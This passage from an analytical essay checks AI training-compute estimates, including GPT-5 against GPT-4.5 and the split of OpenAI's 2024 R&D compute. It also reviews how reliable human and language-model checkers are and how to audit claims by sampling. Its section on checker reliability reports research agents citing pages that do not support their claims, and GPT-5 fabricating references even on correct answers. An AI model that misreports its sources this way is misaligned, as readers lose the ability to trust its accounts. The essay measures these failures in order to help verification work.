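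Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a similar explanation from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who wrote that pre-training "isn't dead" but was waiting while reasoning offered easier gains. Both accounts give good reasons why OpenAI would have used less compute, but neither measures how much it used.

Epoch AI put numbers on the claim in a social media thread. It guessed that reinforcement learning took between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pre-training, gave a median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the total, and judged that the total was probably below 10²⁶. A checker can work out roughly what this implies about pre-training:

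total = pre-training × (1 + reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training)

The geometric mean of 10 and 200 percent is 45 percent, so a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. With pre-training fixed at that value, the range for reinforcement learning gives totals from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The judgment that GPT-5 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP therefore just about holds across the range, provided the pre-training figure isn't too low. The median is half of 10²⁶, so the earlier calculation applies here too, and an error factor of 3 would make the judgment 85 percent likely to be right.

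The comparison also needs a figure for GPT-4.5, and the published ones disagree. The thread puts it above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list has 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently inferred from benchmark scores, and *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, gives about 4 × 10²⁶. For an estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, and said it had more evidence for those inputs than for the FLOP total. The geometric middle of both ranges, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit format, gives

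63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Even with the fewest chips and the shortest run, utilization would have to be as low as 21 percent to produce the listed 6.4 × 10²⁵.

The choice between these figures matters a great deal. The next table shows how likely it is that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 if GPT-5's estimate is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each estimate has an error factor of 3, and the errors are independent:

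| GPT-4.5 estimate (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Probability that GPT-5 used less |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's list | 60% |
| 10²⁶ | Lower limit in Epoch AI's thread | 77% |
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's chips and days | 96% |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | *AI in 2025* | 99% |

The third row has the best support. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the model needed more compute than a single cluster could provide. Lockwood also notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, which suggests a very large model.

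Epoch AI's reasoning implies at least four conditions that would change the assessment. A single review date of September 26, 2026, one year after the article, would be enough for all of them.

| Observation | Who could supply it | Claim it bears on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's active parameters × pre-training tokens exceed 1.7 × 10²⁵ | OpenAI | Pre-training compute | Total at least doubles, to above 10²⁶ FLOP |
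| Reinforcement learning took at least 3 times as much compute as pre-training | OpenAI | Upper limit of 200 percent | Total nearly triples, to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more |
| GPT-5 uses the same base model as GPT-4o | OpenAI | Pre-training compute | Median rises by about 10 percent, and pre-training is no longer a separate guess |
| GPT-4.5 took fewer than 12,000 H100s for four months | OpenAI, Microsoft or analysts of satellite images | GPT-4.5's compute | Comparison reverses; GPT-5's total stays the same |

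The second row assumes 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, and the third uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o.

### Arguments against the GPT-5 estimate

A small model can still take a lot of compute if the developer trains it on enough data. OpenAI appears to have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that it released the same month as GPT-5. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters but took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit format, those hours amount to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 98 trillion tokens. Any reinforcement learning would lower the token count, and 8-bit training would raise it. If OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 on 100 trillion tokens, 167 billion active parameters would have been enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate would allow only about 58 billion. Evidence that GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5 therefore can't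 settle the question without a token count.

The result could also depend on whether the total includes the compute used to train a teacher model, a question Epoch AI also raises. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, and the definition counted all of GPT-4.5's training compute towards GPT-5, then GPT-5's total would necessarily be higher than GPT-4.5's.

### Whether later evidence met any of the conditions

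As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published GPT-5's parameter count, token count or GPU-hours, so none of the first three conditions has been met. No evidence for the fourth has turned up either.

The most relevant new evidence is the log-perplexity figures OpenAI published that month, which measure how badly each base model predicts held-out text. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came after GPT-5, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much newer GPT-5.5. OpenAI's training methods presumably improved after GPT-4.5, so the simplest explanation is that GPT-4.5 had considerably more pre-training compute than the GPT-5 models that followed it.

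This gives Epoch AI only limited support, because a small model trained on a huge amount of text can use as much compute as a larger one and still predict less well. The test text is a snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times, and Mowshowitz mentions doubts about its small size and about a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, before either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so it probably matters less here. The figures also don't cover reinforcement learning, the part of the estimate with the widest range. A checker might judge this graph three times as likely if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 as if it didn't. Odds of 3 to 1 that it used less would then become 9 to 1, or 90 percent, but the estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay the same.

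Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a total for GPT-6 Astra either, but the model was trained on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, so the prediction was likely right. This is to Epoch AI's credit as a forecaster, but it is almost no evidence about how much compute GPT-5 used. Most people would have expected GPT-6 to be larger whatever GPT-5 had used, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

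### Keeping a record of versions

When a condition is met, the analyst should change the estimate and record the date, the old value, the new value and the reason. For instance, if Epoch AI accepted the correction to its worked example on the original Transformer, the entry could read: "Training compute changed from 7.0 × 10¹⁸ to between 9.3 and 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The attention calculation used an input width of 64 instead of 1,024."

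The reason recorded for a change should make clear whether it comes from new evidence, a corrected error or a new definition. A new definition can shift hundreds of values at once, and a reader comparing two versions of a database might mistake the shift for a trend in AI. Keeping old values instead of overwriting them lets people who cited them find out what changed, and lets others measure how accurate an analyst's estimates have been.

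Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which covers the documentation of its database, has three dated entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. The most important change for checkers came in June 2024, when Epoch AI redefined the confidence field in terms of 90 percent confidence intervals, the basis of its present error factors. That entry doesn't include the old definition or indicate whether anyone reassessed the existing labels, so someone with a copy of the database from early 2024 can't tell from the changelog what "Confident" meant at the time. It may not have meant a factor of 3.

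Epoch AI explains its reasons better in the May 2025 entry. It writes that it changed its formula for the power used in training to account for models that predate modern data centers, but it gives neither the old formula nor the new one. According to the July 2025 entry, Epoch AI extended the documentation from notable models to all the models in the database.

The changelog covers changes to the documentation but doesn't record revisions to individual estimates. A reader who finds GPT-4.5's training compute listed as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place and above 10²⁶ FLOP in another can't use the changelog to find out which figure Epoch AI now prefers, or why.

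### Conditions that are too easy or never revisited

The main objection to change conditions is that the author chooses them. An author who wants to keep an estimate can list only observations that will probably never occur, and cite the list as proof of an open mind. The first three conditions for GPT-5 have this weakness, because only OpenAI could meet them and it rarely publishes such details. An author can also write good conditions and never look at them again. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which asks analysts to name indicators that would change their judgments, is open to the same abuse.

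One remedy is to estimate the chance that each condition will be met before the review date. If every chance is below about 5 percent, the list has little practical use. The author should then add observations that outsiders can make, such as satellite images of a data center or a second estimate by a different method. Another remedy is to let someone who doubts the estimate write at least one of the conditions. A critic of the GPT-5 estimate would probably have asked for a token count, because the argument from model size is weakest there.

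To make sure the review happens, the record can name the person responsible as well as the date. That person should publish the result even when nothing has changed. A note such as "Reviewed September 26, 2026; no condition met" takes a minute to write and shows readers that someone has checked the estimate. Publishers with many estimates can also compare their old values with figures that developers later disclosed. If far fewer than 90 percent of those figures fall inside the stated 90 percent ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

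A list of conditions will never be complete. Few people in 2025 would have listed log-perplexity as something OpenAI might publish, yet it was the best later evidence about GPT-5's pre-training. When unexpected evidence appears, the checker should treat it like evidence on the list, estimating how likely it was under each hypothesis and writing those estimates down before working out how they affect the conclusion.

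## How reliable human and automated checkers are

A note that someone has checked an estimate is only as reliable as the checker. Psychologists and software researchers have measured how many errors people overlook, and several recent studies test whether language models can do some of the checking. People and models both miss enough errors that checkers should measure their own reliability rather than assume it.

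### How many errors people make and find

Many compute and cost estimates are spreadsheets, so research on spreadsheet errors is the closest evidence. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 participants got an average of 3.9 percent of cells wrong. If each cell independently has that chance of being wrong, an estimate with 20 calculated cells has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one error, and one with 40 has an 80 percent chance. Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94 percent of them, although companies may be more likely to order an inspection when they suspect a problem.

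People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60 percent of the errors on average. In one study Panko cites, experienced developers searched for 14 errors. Fewer than a tenth of them found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In another, experience made inspectors faster but no more thorough.

Checkers catch some types of error much more often than others. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), inspectors find close to 90 percent of errors only when these are typing and pointing errors in short formulas. They do far worse on faulty logic and omissions. A checker will probably notice a mistyped chip count, but could easily miss that an estimate leaves out a whole stage of training.

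A second person helps, though less than simple probability suggests. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives detection rates for software inspection of 40 to 60 percent for individuals and 70 to 80 percent for groups. Three people who each found half the errors independently would together find 88 percent. Groups probably fall short of that because some errors are hard for everyone. (Panko's later review puts individual inspectors at only 20 to 40 percent, so the starting point is also uncertain.)

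### Measuring whether two people agree

In double coding, two people label the same claims separately and then compare their labels. Suppose they label 50 claims from a compute estimate:

| | Second person: sourced statement | Second person: assumption | Second person: calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: sourced statement | 20 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| First person: assumption | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
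| First person: calculation | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 22 | 16 | 12 | 50 |

They agree on 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 claims, or 80 percent. Some of that agreement would occur even if both labelled at random, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, multiply the shares of claims to which the two people gave each label, then add the products:

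24/50 × 22/50 + 14/50 × 16/50 + 12/50 × 12/50 ≈ 0.36

kappa = (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance is large when one label dominates. If both people labeled 90 percent of the claims as sourced statements and used each of the other two labels for 5 percent, chance agreement would be about 82 percent. Raw agreement of 80 percent would then give a kappa slightly below zero.

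The individual disagreements are often more useful than the score. Six of the ten here are between "sourced statement" and "assumption", so the two people probably disagree about how to label values that a source repeats without giving their origin. They should agree on a rule for those values and relabel the affected rows.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because both people can share a misunderstanding. *GANDR* (2026), which tests a system for answering legal questions, reports another limit of agreement scores. Its two law-trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.85, but they labelled claims that software had extracted from the answers, so their agreement doesn't show whether the software missed any. Two people who label a finished claim table have the same problem, so at least one of them should also split the original text into claims.

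### Can a language model tell whether a page supports a claim?

The best-known test is of SourceCheckup, an automated system that checks whether the sources cited in medical answers support the statements. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, reports a test of the system's judge, GPT-4, on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88.0 percent of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with each other on an average of 85.2 percent. The comparison favors GPT-4 because the majority view of three doctors is a steadier standard than one doctor's opinion.

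*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers wrote a report on 25 topics, planted factual errors and misleading citations in it, and had eight models judge its 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six models drafted the reference labels, and a person reviewed and corrected them. On whether the source supported the claim, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Only 18.4 percent of the pairs were sound, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 82 percent of the time, with a kappa of zero.

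Calculating from the published scores, the top-scoring judge, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted about 15 of the 509 unsupported claims (3 percent) and rejected about 37 of the 115 supported ones (32 percent). At those error rates, a claim table with 90 good citations and 10 bad ones would produce about 39 warnings, 29 of them false alarms. The judge would miss almost no bad citations, but a person would have to check every warning.

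Two other studies got better results. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify five kinds of citation problem, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three newer models with human labels.

| Study | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 284 pairs, 3 doctors | 88 percent |
| Leung and colleagues | 8 models | 624 pairs, 1 reviewer | Kappa 0.58 to 0.70 |
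| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 items for each of 5 tasks, 3 annotators | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | About 100 claims for each of 2 annotators | 80 to 95 percent |
| *GANDR* | The system's own checker | 131 claims on which 2 annotators agreed | Kappa 0.28, or 46 percent |

The spread is wide partly because the tasks differ. *GANDR*'s checker had to choose among four verdicts, and it often agreed with the annotators that a claim lacked support but disagreed about which verdict applied. A yes-or-no question is easier, so a model should first judge only whether the passage supports the claim. People also apply different standards. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

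A model can also rely too much on other information it is given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models check whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of which documents had replaced others. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts. Three of the four models largely recovered when the record was labeled as unverified or incomplete. Someone who gives a model a list of known corrections or withdrawals should therefore tell it that the list may be incomplete. Hiding the "check result" column of a claim table from the model is also safer.

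### How often research agents cite pages that don't support them

Research agents are language models that search the web and write reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions that required several sources. For the frontier models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and over 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. Raising the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

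These rates may be too pessimistic. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 manual reviews. The scoring also treated a citation at the end of a passage as support for every uncited sentence before it, which the writer may not have intended. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper reports, because success rates such as 83.3 and 96.7 percent are impossible with 130 queries but fit 30.

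Other tests give different rates. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of SourceCheckup, evaluated seven models on 800 medical questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. About 30 percent of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. Failure rates from 6 to 61 percent vary too much to apply to a particular report, but even the lowest would leave about six bad citations in a table of 100.

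A model's citation can also be wrong when its answer is correct. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, including some attached to correct answers.

### How often invented references reach published papers

Some references point to works that don't exist because a language model made them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before language models became common. They estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in four archives in 2025. By August of that year, the rate ranged from 0.21 percent of references on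 bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, to 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences. Journals caught few of them. When the researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.

An audit in *The Lancet* found a far lower rate for biomedical papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), which compares the two studies, gives the share of affected papers as one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

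Both studies cover PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, so they can be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27 percent of its references are invented. With about 51 references per paper, that is one invented reference for every seven papers, dozens of times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with an identifying number and confirmed individual cases, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across all references. Both studies found a steep rise, and that finding is better established than either study's rate.

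Peer reviewers miss invented references as well. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 such references that GPTZero, which sells detection software, found in 53 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Reviewers don't normally look up every reference, so this doesn't measure how well people spot invented ones when they do.

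Automated detectors often flag good references as bad. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. The tools missed between 1 and 15 of the bad references and wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones. The most sensitive, RefChecker, missed only one, but more than half of its warnings were false. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checking confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented.

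A detector's raw output can become a misleading statistic if nobody checks it by hand. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17 percent of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers were "phantoms", but it also attributed 78.5 percent of these to errors in extracting text from the PDFs. Only 48 citations, under 1 percent of the total, had no recognizable match.

### Which parts to automate

Arithmetic is the clearest case for automation. A short script repeats a calculation exactly and applies a corrected input to every row that depends on it. But it also repeats a wrong formula. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors that others had made unintentionally, while two inspection programs were almost useless. Many of the errors were in the spreadsheet author's plan, so the formulas could look normal. Those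 programs are old, and a modern language model may do better, but the study shows why a person should choose the formula before software runs it.

Automated tools are also well suited to finding passages. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, research agents nearly always found working, relevant pages, and a person can compare a quoted passage with the page in seconds. The checker should ask the agent for the exact words and search for them on the page, because a summary can contain the same mistake as the claim.

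Sorting many records into fixed categories can also work if someone measures the error rate. Epoch AI's number-format classifier was wrong on about 8 of the 192 models in its test set. That 4 percent error rate is tolerable for a trend across hundreds of models, but anyone checking a single estimate still needs to get the format from the original paper.

A person should judge whether a claim's original source could have known it. This often depends on facts missing from the document, such as who had access to a company's accounts or what an investor would gain from a rumor. None of these studies tests language models on that question, so the case for leaving it to people is mostly indirect. Each of Leung and colleagues' six labelling models matched the human decision on only 43 to 67 percent of the pairs where the models had disagreed about support. People also judge sources inconsistently,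 as the Army's experience with the Admiralty code showed. A model can still help by listing reasons for doubt, as long as a person makes the decision and writes down why.

### Auditing a sample

Nobody can recheck everything in a long analysis, but checking a random sample gives an upper limit on how many errors remain. The auditor should decide what counts as an error, number the claims, and let software pick the sample, because people tend to choose claims that are easy to check.

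Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If 5 percent of all the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean sample is the solution to

(1 − error rate)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which is 4.9 percent. A clean sample of 60 therefore still allows an error rate of about 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size, so getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 claims without an error.

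If the auditor finds three errors in 60, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 14 percent. The lower limit is the error rate at which three or more errors would turn up 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would turn up equally often. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 58) and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 57) give the two limits. The same method gives an interval of about 2 to 8 percent for Epoch AI's number formats.

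These limits assume that the auditor notices every error in the sample. An auditor who finds only 60 percent of errors, the average in the spreadsheet experiments, should divide the limits by 0.6. The clean sample is then consistent with an error rate of up to about 8 percent, and a sample with three errors is consistent with a rate of about 2 to 23 percent. The limits are tighter when the sample covers most of a small table. If a table has only 80 claims and the 60 sampled are all correct, at most two errors are likely to remain among the other 20.

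A random sample measures the average error rate, but it will probably miss some of the claims that most affect the conclusion. Suppose an analysis has 200 claims and the result depends mainly on five of them. A random sample of 60 has about a 0.2 percent chance of including all five. If 5 percent of claims are wrong, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five is wrong, and a single error there could change the result by a factor of 2 or more. The checker should therefore verify all five, preferably with a second person working independently, and sample from the other 195. For GPT-4's compute, the claims to check in full would be the chip count, the training duration and the utilization.

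The auditor should report the two groups separately, because adding the five fully checked claims to the sample would make the error rate for the rest less accurate. Correcting the errors found in the sample doesn't fix those outside it. If 3 of 60 sampled claims were wrong, the 135 unsampled claims probably contain about seven more errors. If that is too many for the purpose, the auditor has to check the remaining claims too.

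## A complete check: how OpenAI's 2024 compute was divided

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its 2024 computing budget. It estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If that is right, a competitor who already knew what works could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. The estimate combines leaked financial documents, satellite images and guesses, so it is a good test of the whole procedure.

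### The exact claim

Epoch AI's calculation supports the claim that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released from about April 2024 to March 2025 accounted for less than half of the company's 2024 spending on R&D compute. This is narrower than the title Epoch AI gave the finding, "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments".

The title differs from this in two ways. First, "OpenAI's 2024 compute" includes inference, which means running finished models for users and which Epoch AI estimates at another $1.8 billion. Second, the spending on experiments was not measured directly. Epoch AI subtracted the final runs from the R&D total, so the remaining amount, about $4.5 billion, also covers basic research, synthetic training data, models that OpenAI never released, and the final run of any model that it trained in 2024 but released after March 2025. AIgazine's retelling labels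 the entire $5 billion "R&D experiments", even though it lists GPT-4.5's final training run as part of that total.

Two definitions belong above the claim table, because compute is measured in dollars of cloud rental rather than FLOP, and the total excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

### Where the spending totals come from

Epoch AI starts from three reported figures for 2024, which it credits to The Information and The New York Times: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". Amortized means that OpenAI spread the expense over several years' accounts.

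The Information's article, *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024), drew on projections that OpenAI had sent to possible investors, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*. TheWrap gives the same $3 billion for training but rounds inference to $2 billion. The New York Times had reported on investor documents two weeks before The Information's article, as Ma (2024) recounts in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*. RightsTech's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (2024) quotes the newspaper as attributing the estimate of a $5 billion loss to a financial professional who had analyzed those documents.

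Both newspapers' figures therefore come from OpenAI, which had access to its own accounts but had to project the last quarter of the year. According to TheWrap, OpenAI was also promoting a measure of profit that excludes training costs, which gave it a reason to classify borderline expenses as training. Doing so would inflate the R&D total and make the final runs look like a smaller share of it.

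Epoch AI checks the totals against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its known losses. When the investor documents leaked, this was hardly an independent check, because the revenue figure came from the same documents. Later articles don't add much. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes "a new report from The Information", but The Decoder's summary of the 2024 article contains the same $14 billion loss for 2026, $44 billion of losses through 2028 and $340 million of cash spent in half a year.

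### The claim table

For the final training runs, Epoch AI's low and high values for each input are its 10th and 90th percentiles, so the error factors below describe 80 percent ranges. These are narrower than the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's database. Only rows with an outside source have an Admiralty grade.

| No. | Claim | Label | Source or inputs | Grade | Check result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
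| 1 | Training compute cost $3 billion | Sourced statement | OpenAI's investor documents | B2 | Traced to origin; partly a projection | Unclear where training ends and research begins |
| 2 | Research compute cost $1 billion, amortized | Sourced statement | Same documents | B3 | Traced to origin; wording unclear | See row 3 |
| 3 | The amortization period was two years | Assumption | Epoch AI | – | Tested at one and three years | Research compute of $1 billion to $3 billion |
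| 4 | R&D compute cost $5 billion | Calculation | Rows 1 to 3 | – | Arithmetic correct | $4 billion to $6 billion |
| 5 | GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | Assumption | Satellite images and a third-party estimate | B3 | Fits within OpenAI's total capacity | Factor of 1.6 |
| 6 | The run took 90 to 165 days | Assumption | "Likely" from May to September | F3 | Those months allow 93 to 152 days | Factor of 1.4 |
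| 7 | An H100-hour cost $1.50 to $3 | Assumption | Industry prices | – | OpenAI may have paid more | Factor of 1.4 |
| 8 | GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million | Calculation | Rows 5 to 7 | – | Reproduced at $390 million | Factor of 1.9 |
| 9 | GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Assumption | Epoch AI | – | Contains Epoch AI's database value, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Factor of 2.2 |
| 10 | GPT-4o mini took 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Assumption | Epoch AI | – | Small effect | Factor of 3.2 |
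| 11 | Sora Turbo, a video model, took 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Assumption | Epoch AI | – | Moderate effect | Factor of 10 |
| 12 | Each o-series reasoning model took 1 to 30 percent of its base model's compute | Assumption | Epoch AI | – | Sensitive to utilization | Factor of 5.5 |
| 13 | Other models took 1 to 100 percent of GPT-4o's compute | Assumption | Epoch AI | – | Small effect | Factor of 10 |
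| 14 | Final runs cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of R&D compute | Calculation | Rows 4 and 7 to 13 | – | Reproduced at $450 million, or 9 percent | 3 to 38 percent at the extremes |

Several rows depend on each other. Rows 1 and 2 have the same origin. An error in the estimate of GPT-4o's compute carries over into rows 12 and 13, and the hourly price affects the cost of every final run. Epoch AI doesn't make clear whether the percentage in row 12 applies to each o-series model or to all of them together, so the table uses the reading that gives the higher cost.

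Row 3 is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI doubles the reported $1 billion because a two-year schedule puts half of each year's spending into that year's accounts. But the same schedule would also put half of 2023's spending on research compute into the 2024 accounts. If OpenAI spent $500 million in 2023, it spent $1.5 billion in 2024, not $2 billion. If spending grew between the two years, the 2024 figure was at least $1 billion.

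### Recalculating the final runs

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. The geometric middle of Epoch AI's three ranges gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $15 million at 40 percent utilization and the same price. The low column below uses the low FLOP values, 50 percent utilization and $1.50 an hour. The high column uses the high FLOP values, 30 percent utilization and $3 an hour.

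| Final training runs | Low ($ million) | Central ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 130 | 390 | 1,190 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 33 | 140 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 5 | 28 |
| Sora Turbo | 1 | 15 | 281 |
| o-series | Under 1 | 6 | 143 |
| Other models | Under 1 | 3 | 140 |
| Total | 140 | 450 | 1,920 |
| Share of $5 billion | 3% | 9% | 38% |

Denain and Wu give OpenAI's share as 9.6 percent, or $480 million. The small gap is not a concern, because the median of a sum of lopsided ranges is usually higher than the sum of their medians.

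Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Input | Range tested | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5's chips | 40,000 to 100,000 | 6 to 14% |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 to $3 | 6 to 13% |
| GPT-4.5's duration | 90 to 165 days | 7 to 12% |
| R&D compute | $6 billion to $4 billion | 8 to 11% |
| Sora Turbo's compute | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 to 12% |

A second method does not use prices for the final runs. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet at the end of each year, and Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 384,000. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate during 2024, it averaged about 214,000 chips, or 1.88 billion chip-hours over the year. If R&D's share of chip-hours equaled its share of spending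 (5/6.8, or 74 percent), it used 1.38 billion. The final runs in the central column took about 214 million chip-hours, or 16 percent of the R&D total.

That is nearly double the first result because of the difference in hourly price. Dividing the $6.8 billion compute bill by 1.88 billion hours gives $3.60 an hour, well above Epoch AI's range. OpenAI may have paid more than the market rate, the bill may cover storage and other services, or the fleet may have been larger than the power figures suggest. Epoch AI found a similar mismatch when it estimated the fleet from spending and got 506,000 chips at the end of 2024 instead of 384,000. A fair range for the share is therefore 9 to 16 percent.

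### What it would take to reverse "most"

For the narrow claim to be false, the final runs would have to cost over $2.5 billion, more than five times the central estimate. Even with every input in the table at its high value, they would still make up less than half of R&D compute spending, at 38 percent if the total was $5 billion or 48 percent if it was only $4 billion.

GPT-4.5 alone is very unlikely to close the gap. To do so at the central duration and price, its training run would have needed about 390,000 H100s. That is slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of the year, several months after the run is thought to have finished.

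Low utilization in reinforcement learning is a more serious threat to the claim. Epoch AI used "standardized assumptions" about utilization for all the models it priced from FLOP, and doesn't mention a lower rate for the o-series. Denain and Wu's later range for reinforcement learning goes down to 1 percent. At that rate, an o-series total of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is inside the range in row 12, would cost about $2 billion and reverse the claim. This combination is possible but hard to believe, because it would also take 970 million chip-hours, around half of what OpenAI had in 2024, even counting the chips that served ChatGPT.

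If the ranges are right and the errors are log-normal and independent, the chance that final runs took more than half of R&D compute is below 1 percent. A more cautious estimate is about 5 percent, because the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a model is missing from the list or that a line in the investor documents was misread.

The final runs' share would be larger in FLOP than in dollars, since chips tend to sit idle more during experiments. But the final runs were 9 percent of spending, so they would need ten times the utilization of everything else to reach half of the FLOP.

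The claim in the title of Epoch AI's analysis is easier to overturn. Half of OpenAI's total compute spending was $3.4 billion, and R&D compute spending outside the final runs was $4.55 billion. If more than $1.15 billion of that $4.55 billion went to synthetic data, or to full-scale training of models that OpenAI hadn't released by March 2025, then experiments took less than half of the total. One failed or delayed run the size of GPT-4.5 would account for a third of the $1.15 billion.

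### Change conditions

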